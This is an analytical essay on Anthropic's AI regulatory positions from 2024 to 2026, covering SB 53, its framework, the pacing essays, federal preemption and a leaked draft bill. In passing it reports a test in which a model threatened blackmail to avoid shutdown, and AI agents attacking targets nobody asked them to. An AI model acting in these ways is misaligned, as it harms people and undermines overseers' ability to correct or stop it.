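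Suppose the company releases the model without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. If SB 53 applied, the outcome would depend on whether the company had promised to run the test. The framework would require an evaluation of each of the four risks regardless of what the company had promised. This largely removes the advantage of promising less, although a developer could still choose an easy test. A penalty of 1 per cent of revenue would be $7 million for this company and $500 million for one earning $50 billion, whereas SB 53's maximum for either is $1 million per violation. Under the main blocking option, the agency could also stop the smaller company from deploying further covered models until it had done the required testing.

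Suppose the company runs the test and its evaluator concludes the risk is low, but the agency's own scientists think the model would give a terrorist serious help. If legislators have adopted the limit on discretion, the agency can't act on its scientists' view. It would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified or compromised, or lacked time or access. Whether the agency can block the model therefore depends largely on the evaluator's opinion. If the law included this limit but not the measures against evaluator shopping, developers would have considerable influence over that opinion.

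### What changed after 2024

The framework reverses several of the positions Anthropic took on SB 1047, as a comparison with its July 2024 letter makes clear.

| | Anthropic in July 2024 | Anthropic in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | An agency to enforce the rules, review the criteria for coverage and possibly license evaluators |
| Content of safety plans | Left to the developer | Must address four risks, with outside review of the developer's risk reports |
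| Pre-harm enforcement | Only for missing or unimplemented plans, false statements and imminent catastrophe | Penalties for skipped evaluations and unreported incidents; optional bans where an assessment finds significant risk |
| Whistleblowers | Direct employees reporting false statements or breaches of the plan | Employees and contractors reporting compliance concerns or serious risks to public safety |
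| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |

Anthropic kept some of its earlier caution. The framework includes an optional limit on the agency's discretion, which addresses Anthropic's 2024 concern about an inexperienced regulator. It keeps the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents but omits SB 53's 24-hour rule for imminent danger. It also defines a reportable incident much as SB 53 does, so it probably would not have covered the Hugging Face hack either.

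New evidence explains part of the change. Mythos Preview made at least one of the risks definite enough to test for, which was the condition Amodei had set. He had also told Newsom that aviation-style rules might make sense in two to three years, and he asked for them 22 months later, so he seems to have been following his own timetable rather than abruptly changing his mind.

It doesn't explain the new position on contractors, because a model's hacking ability has no bearing on whether a contractor should be able to report a danger safely. The framework gives no reason for that change. Amodei also explained the earlier, more modest proposals by saying that transparency and similar measures had "felt like all that was possible" when most policymakers preferred to leave AI alone. That explanation fits SB 1047 poorly, since the state Senate had already passed a stricter bill almost unanimously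 when Anthropic asked the Assembly to loosen it.

### The pacing essays

By September, Amodei's position had changed again. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the start of the summer, mainly because models were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of AI agents worked together against targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in six to twelve months, a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

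He had thought proposals to slow down made little sense in 2023, because developers could not have used the time well. Models were too weak then to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models. He thought "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

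Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, access similar to an employee's, so they could check training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that some agreements between competitors would face legal obstacles and need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed the industry's request for an antitrust exemption as "a ruse".

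On 30 November, Amodei turned the idea into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and evaluators inside the companies would become mandatory. Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block internal training and deployment, as well as commercial releases, if they posed an unacceptable risk to the public, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The June framework had dealt only with deployment.

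The most novel proposal was a waiting period. After a developer finished a much stronger model, its researchers would have to keep using the previous one for a time before using the new model to improve the next. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days and compared the wait to a control rod in a reactor. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself. Parekh (2026) noted in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that staff may still use the new model for safety and security work during those days, and that Amodei described the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company was moving more than 100 additional technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards.

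The fifth principle would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Amodei had considered capping the computing power that companies spend on capabilities research. He now preferred to let a qualified agency block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security, because this rewards companies for making models safer. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, called this rule combined with the power over training "close to a license to train". He contrasted it with an essay OpenAI's leaders published hours later, which also called for limits on capability but gave government no role in enforcing them.

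Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. A pause would delay AI's benefits and, if authoritarian states kept going, might let them build the most powerful systems first. He also believes developers can build AI safely, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. To keep a slowdown from helping China, he would combine it with tighter export controls on chips, a block on Chinese access to foreign data centres and better protection of model weights. Export controls would help preserve the American lead but wouldn't automatically lengthen it, so the lead still limits how long American companies can wait.

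### Evaluators, thresholds and political abuse

There may be too few qualified evaluators. Anthropic says that a mature independent evaluation industry "does not yet exist", but it would give developers only six months to engage an evaluator. It proposes public or pooled funding to grow the field, and suggests that a government agency might eventually do the evaluations. In the meantime, a few small organisations would have to examine some of the richest companies in the world. Requiring one evaluator per developer is feasible because so few developers would qualify, but random assignment requires several evaluators to choose from.

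David Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) objected to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors. Karpf, a political scientist, argued that bank supervisors have an effect only when serious government penalties back them up. That was a fair criticism of Anthropic's voluntary arrangement with METR. It applies less to the November outline, which would place evaluators alongside an agency that can block models, though Congress would have to pass it first.

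Thresholds based on computing power are crude, and Anthropic expects the amount needed to train a dangerous model to fall. It recommends reviewing the criteria every year and perhaps adopting a capability threshold later. Until then, a developer that earns $400 million and spends $900 million on research would be exempt, however dangerous its model was. Newsom had raised a similar objection to SB 1047. Capability thresholds would fit the danger better, but someone would have to measure a model's capability before the law could apply to it, so the law would depend even more on the scarce evaluators.

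A government could also use a blocking power to punish a company it disliked or favour one it liked. Amodei takes this risk seriously, and wrote in the June essay that AI might soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. The framework's safeguards would make abuse harder, especially if the agency had to persuade a court, but that requirement would also slow the agency down in an emergency. The November proposal increases the danger of abuse, because an agency deciding whether to block a training run would be judging an unfinished model. It would have much less evidence than it would for a finished one, and the company would find it harder to prove the agency wrong. Amodei asked for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The June framework's narrow list of violations, written for deployed models, would need substantial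 changes to cover training.

### Is it enough?

Many of the critics who take catastrophic risk most seriously think the plan is too weak. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the waiting period in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The exact figures depend on the group's assumptions, but this explanation is persuasive, and four months is far short of the year or two Amodei hoped for in September.

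In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was scathing about the 14-day wait. If it took six more generations of models to reach a critical level of capability, the waits would total only 84 days. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed with Amodei that companies should remain liable for the harm they cause even when they comply with regulation. But he found the safety standard that Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate".

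The waiting period is only one of Amodei's five principles. Under the capability thresholds, a model could be delayed much longer if an agency found its safeguards inadequate. The length of the delay would depend on where legislators set the thresholds, which Anthropic's critics can't yet assess.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), called the essay a step in the right direction but disagreed about how much time developers need. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. If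 Lifland is right about the time needed, no domestic law can provide enough of it, and Amodei's third step, agreement with authoritarian governments, matters more than the five principles.

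## 2025–2026: federal preemption, state laws and the charge of regulatory capture

If Congress passes a law on frontier models, it will have to decide what happens to the state laws that Anthropic supported in 2025 and 2026. Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, can leave the public better or worse protected, depending on what Congress puts in place of the state rules. Anthropic has always preferred a federal law in principle, but the conditions on which it would accept preemption have changed several times.

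### The ten-year moratorium

In October 2024, Anthropic wanted Congress to regulate catastrophic risk but treated state law as a backstop because it doubted Congress would act in time. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years without putting federal safety rules in their place.

Amodei opposed the moratorium in a guest essay in the New York Times on 5 June 2025. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he urged Congress to write transparency rules instead of freezing state regulation. He described an internal test in which Anthropic's newest model threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair unless the user dropped a plan to shut it down. He called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument", arguing that nobody could predict what AI would do within ten years. He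 also accepted that a federal transparency standard, once adopted, could supersede state laws.

Critics thought even this underestimated the burden of state regulation. Reason, a libertarian magazine, quoted the policy analyst Matthew Mittelsteadt, who supported a national transparency rule but warned that fifty state versions could "actually make models less legible". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, pointed out that leading state proposals also included audits, liability and criminal penalties. The final SB 53 had neither audits nor criminal penalties. A developer can also handle a few similar laws by meeting the strictest deadline in any of them, although this gets harder as more states pass their own.

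The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. The moratorium's supporters then tried to attach a new version to the annual defence bill, but failed. LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI) explained that Republicans would need seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster and pass a moratorium through the normal legislative process.

President Trump tried another route in December 2025, with an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect as planned in January. Anthropic kept supporting state legislation, including New York's RAISE Act. Amodei has since said the company spent heavily fighting several attempts at preemption in 2025 and 2026. Much of that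 work was private, so outsiders can't easily judge how hard the company fought.

### The June 2026 clause

In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic said Congress should not preempt state laws unless it enacts a rigorous regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in the framework. Those measures include outside evaluation and a way to block dangerous models, so a federal disclosure law would no longer be enough to win Anthropic's support for preemption.

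Even a strong federal law would displace state rules only on the functions that Congress expressly took over. Anthropic's examples are catastrophic-risk testing of covered models, the licensing of evaluators and closely related reporting duties. If Congress set up a federal testing regime, California could no longer require its own tests for the same risks. It could still regulate chatbots for children or an employer's use of AI in hiring, and its residents could still sue developers under state statutes or for negligence.

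The clause also covers implied preemption, where Congress has not said that federal law overrides state law. American courts sometimes infer that it does, either because Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left the states no room or because a state rule obstructs a federal purpose. Anthropic wants Congress to rule out such inferences and tell courts to resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states.

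Under Anthropic's clause, complying with the federal rules would give a developer no immunity, safe harbour or presumption against liability under state law. Suppose a developer passes every federal test, then ignores its own engineers' warnings that criminals are using the model to attack hospitals. The tests cover only the dangers regulators anticipated, while a negligence claim depends on whether the developer took reasonable care given what it knew. With a safe harbour, passing the tests could end the hospitals' lawsuit. Without one, the suit could go ahead, with the test results as one piece of evidence. The clause therefore preserves the threat of liability that Anthropic relied on in its 2024 alternative to SB 1047.

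That protection may be weaker than it looks. Under the car-safety statute in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), compliance with federal standards did not exempt manufacturers from common-law liability. The Supreme Court still rejected a claim over a missing airbag, because a duty to install one would have conflicted with a federal plan to phase in airbags and similar devices gradually. An AI developer could likewise argue that a verdict against it conflicts with a federal decision to allow its model's release. Anthropic's rule of narrow interpretation would help the injured party, but Congress would have to draft it carefully.

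### The Obernolte–Trahan bills

Congress was already working on a bargain of this kind. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had tried for months to find a Democrat to support a bill preempting state AI laws. According to LawAI, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, partly because Anthropic had announced what Claude Mythos could do in cybersecurity. The two released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026 and introduced the FRONTIER Act in July.

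Their partnership fits a historical pattern. The Carnegie Endowment found that major preemption laws have typically been bipartisan, and that they are most likely to pass when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal rule. The best time to pass one seems to be after state laws have begun to conflict but before they are entrenched. Differences between state laws usually justify preemption only if the industry also has a national market, in which economies of scale outweigh the benefits of local choice. Frontier AI probably meets that condition, since a developer sells the same model in every state.

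Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, drew the opposite conclusion about the June draft, which would have preempted state laws for three years. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, he used Amodei's 2025 essay to argue that even three years was too long, because independent legislatures try different ideas at once and cover ground that a single regulator would miss. He wanted Congress to set a minimum for the most serious risks and let states go further. SB 53's first year supports him to some extent, because California found a gap in the law's definition of an incident and began working to fix it within months.

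### The leaked draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) said Politico relied on three people who knew about the lobbying.

Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). To block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could have suspended one.

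In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act on evaluators and blocking. The table adds Anthropic's published position.

| | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| State frontier-safety laws, such as SB 53 | Displaced only under a rigorous federal regime, and only in functions Congress expressly takes over | Displaced | Displaced |
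| State child-safety laws | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| State power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Kept unless Congress expressly takes it over | No similar ban | States could not use it |
| Evaluators | Published standards, possibly licensing | Standards and licensing | Self-certification |

The draft appeared to fail Anthropic's own test for preemption. It would have displaced the laws of California, New York and Illinois without matching the framework's strongest measures. Developers could have paid their evaluators directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price, the "evaluator shopping" Anthropic had warned about in June. Under the draft, Commerce could never have set standards for evaluators or for what made a model safe, so only a new act of Congress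 could have strengthened the rules.

The court would have decided every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have had to weigh the harm to the developer, its users and the public from blocking a model. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not also require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. He thought the draft would probably make models harder to block than under existing law, and said it had made him "viscerally angry".

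Hashim praised the draft's provisions on security, models escaping containment and automated AI research, all of which he considered better than FRONTIER's. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have preempted.

### Anthropic's explanations

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics within days. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced much of his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft translated the framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices. He said it left room for state whistleblower laws and common-law liability, and favoured the states where the text was ambiguous. He conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough", and promised to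 make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended including preemption at all on the grounds that some members of Congress would not pass a law that left the states unconstrained.

Cimino defended the casualty and damage thresholds by saying they came from California law. But SB 53 uses them to define which risks a developer must plan for, while the draft used them to define what the government had to prove was imminent before it could stop anything. A model that had just carried out a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, could have stayed in use unless Commerce showed that far worse harm was imminent.

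He also said that since 2024 Anthropic had accepted preemption only in return for a very strong federal standard. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's June 2025 essay, in which a transparency standard was enough.

Amodei gave a fuller account on X in early December, which a Chinese news site translated in full (凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026)). He took responsibility for two mistakes: packaging the text so that it looked like a complete bill, and making its preemption language too broad. He said he had not read the text because he did not regard it as a serious attempt to pass a law. If it had been, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks discussing it in Washington, much as he had worked on SB 1047.

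This plausibly explains why the text was so poor, but it is not very reassuring. Congressional offices had asked Anthropic what it wanted the law to look like, and they had no way of knowing that its chief executive hadn't checked the answer. In the same statement, Amodei also insisted that the company advocated the same positions in private as it published, but the draft departed from those published positions, whether or not he intended it to.

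He then changed the company's position again. Anthropic would support the five principles in his November essay, with federal law serving mainly as a minimum that states could exceed. This would leave states more power than the June clause, which would have let Congress exclude them from the functions it took over. It also gives Republicans who want a single national rule less reason to vote for a bill, the difficulty Cimino had described.

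### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated firm shapes regulation to its own advantage, for example to burden competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the best-known accusation in October 2025, when he wrote on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Axios reported that he also called Amodei's November 2026 plan regulatory capture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he has argued that safeguards for advanced systems could burden smaller companies and independent developers more heavily.

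Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose essay on fearing AI had prompted the 2025 attack, called the attack perplexing and said the company agreed with the administration on many issues. Amodei replied that harming start-ups made no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, and pointed to SB 53's revenue threshold. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". His endorsement is evidence of the company's reputation among some investors, but it doesn't address who pays for regulation.

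Unlike Sacks, who thinks Anthropic wants rules strong enough to hurt its competitors, other critics think it wants rules too weak to hurt Anthropic itself. Hashim saw the leaked draft as the work of a company protecting itself from a "capricious executive branch". Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, accused Anthropic of trying to write its own laws and called the draft "a bad joke".

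### Who pays and who gains

Sacks's claim about start-ups is weak with regard to the laws' direct costs. SB 53 has exemptions for smaller companies, which Anthropic praised when it endorsed the bill, and few start-ups come close to the June framework's revenue or research spending thresholds.

Medium-sized competitors are at greater risk. If evaluators, risk reports and extra security cost every covered developer $20 million a year, that would be 4 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 0.04 per cent for one earning $50 billion. Anthropic would gain an advantage over the smaller company but none over Google or OpenAI, which could pay just as easily. Open-weight developers, who cannot recall their models, might also suffer. When Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of extracting information from Claude, some researchers suspected that Anthropic's real aim was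 to have the US government ban Chinese open-weight models.

Anthropic also gains when the law makes its competitors pay for precautions it already takes. This is consistent with regulatory capture, but a company that sincerely believed in those precautions would want the same law. Amodei argues in his November essay that safety practices also help Anthropic recruit, and that competitors become interested in copying a practice when candidates say it is why they chose Anthropic. In his view, the company's interests and the public's largely coincide here, so its support for such laws is weak evidence of which it values more.

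The leaked draft is more informative because its limits on blocking would have protected Anthropic directly. The company had good reason to fear arbitrary government power, since an export-control directive from the Trump administration had led it to take two of its models offline for everyone. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that when Anthropic published the June framework, it was also fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply-chain risk and preparing to sell shares to the public.

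In his December statement, Amodei defended court review on other grounds. He argued that an agency with unlimited discretion never has to develop a disciplined process and so may end up approving too much, while one that must justify its decisions to a court tends to be more rigorous. This is a serious argument for judicial review, but it doesn't explain why the court should have had to consider only the harm of blocking a model, or why states should have lost the power to suspend one. Mowshowitz would let the government take a dangerous model down first and have the developer challenge the order quickly in court. The company would still get a hearing, but only after it had lost sales.

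### Political spending

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The group also opposes preempting state laws unless Congress enacts stronger protections. Its main opponent is Leading the Future, a network of political committees whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leading the Future raised about $125 million in 2025 and campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Amodei has described Anthropic's spending as a counterweight.

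The donation shows that Anthropic cares about the outcome, but a company seeking regulatory capture would also fund candidates who supported its preferred rules. The use of the money to defend state laws is somewhat better evidence of conviction, since a single weak federal law would have been cheaper for Anthropic to comply with.

### Evidence of conviction

In October 2026, Amodei and Calvin argued about what would count as proof. In his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei listed choices that had lost Anthropic money or political favour, including its strict biological safeguards, the delayed release of Mythos, its refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies and its support for SB 53 when regulation was unpopular. Calvin's list included the leaked draft, a revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and a letter telling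 Congress that hacking by Claude was best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, an account Anthropic later retracted. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter and the draft better, but defended the policy revision as necessary flexibility.

Most of Amodei's examples are real sacrifices, but several concern how Anthropic runs its business, and a company can be careful with its own products while lobbying for lenient laws. His claims about lobbying are harder to verify. He says Anthropic wrote a stronger version of SB 53 that the bill's authors had to weaken so that at least one other large developer would stay neutral. He also says the company played a key role in Illinois's law and has since sought bills stricter than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. If Anthropic published the drafts and amendments it sent to legislators, outsiders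 could compare them with its essays.

The next federal bill will be another test. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for the November proposals, so Congress may well offer the company a weaker law that overrides the states. A self-interested company would be tempted to accept, but the position Amodei took in December would require Anthropic to oppose it.
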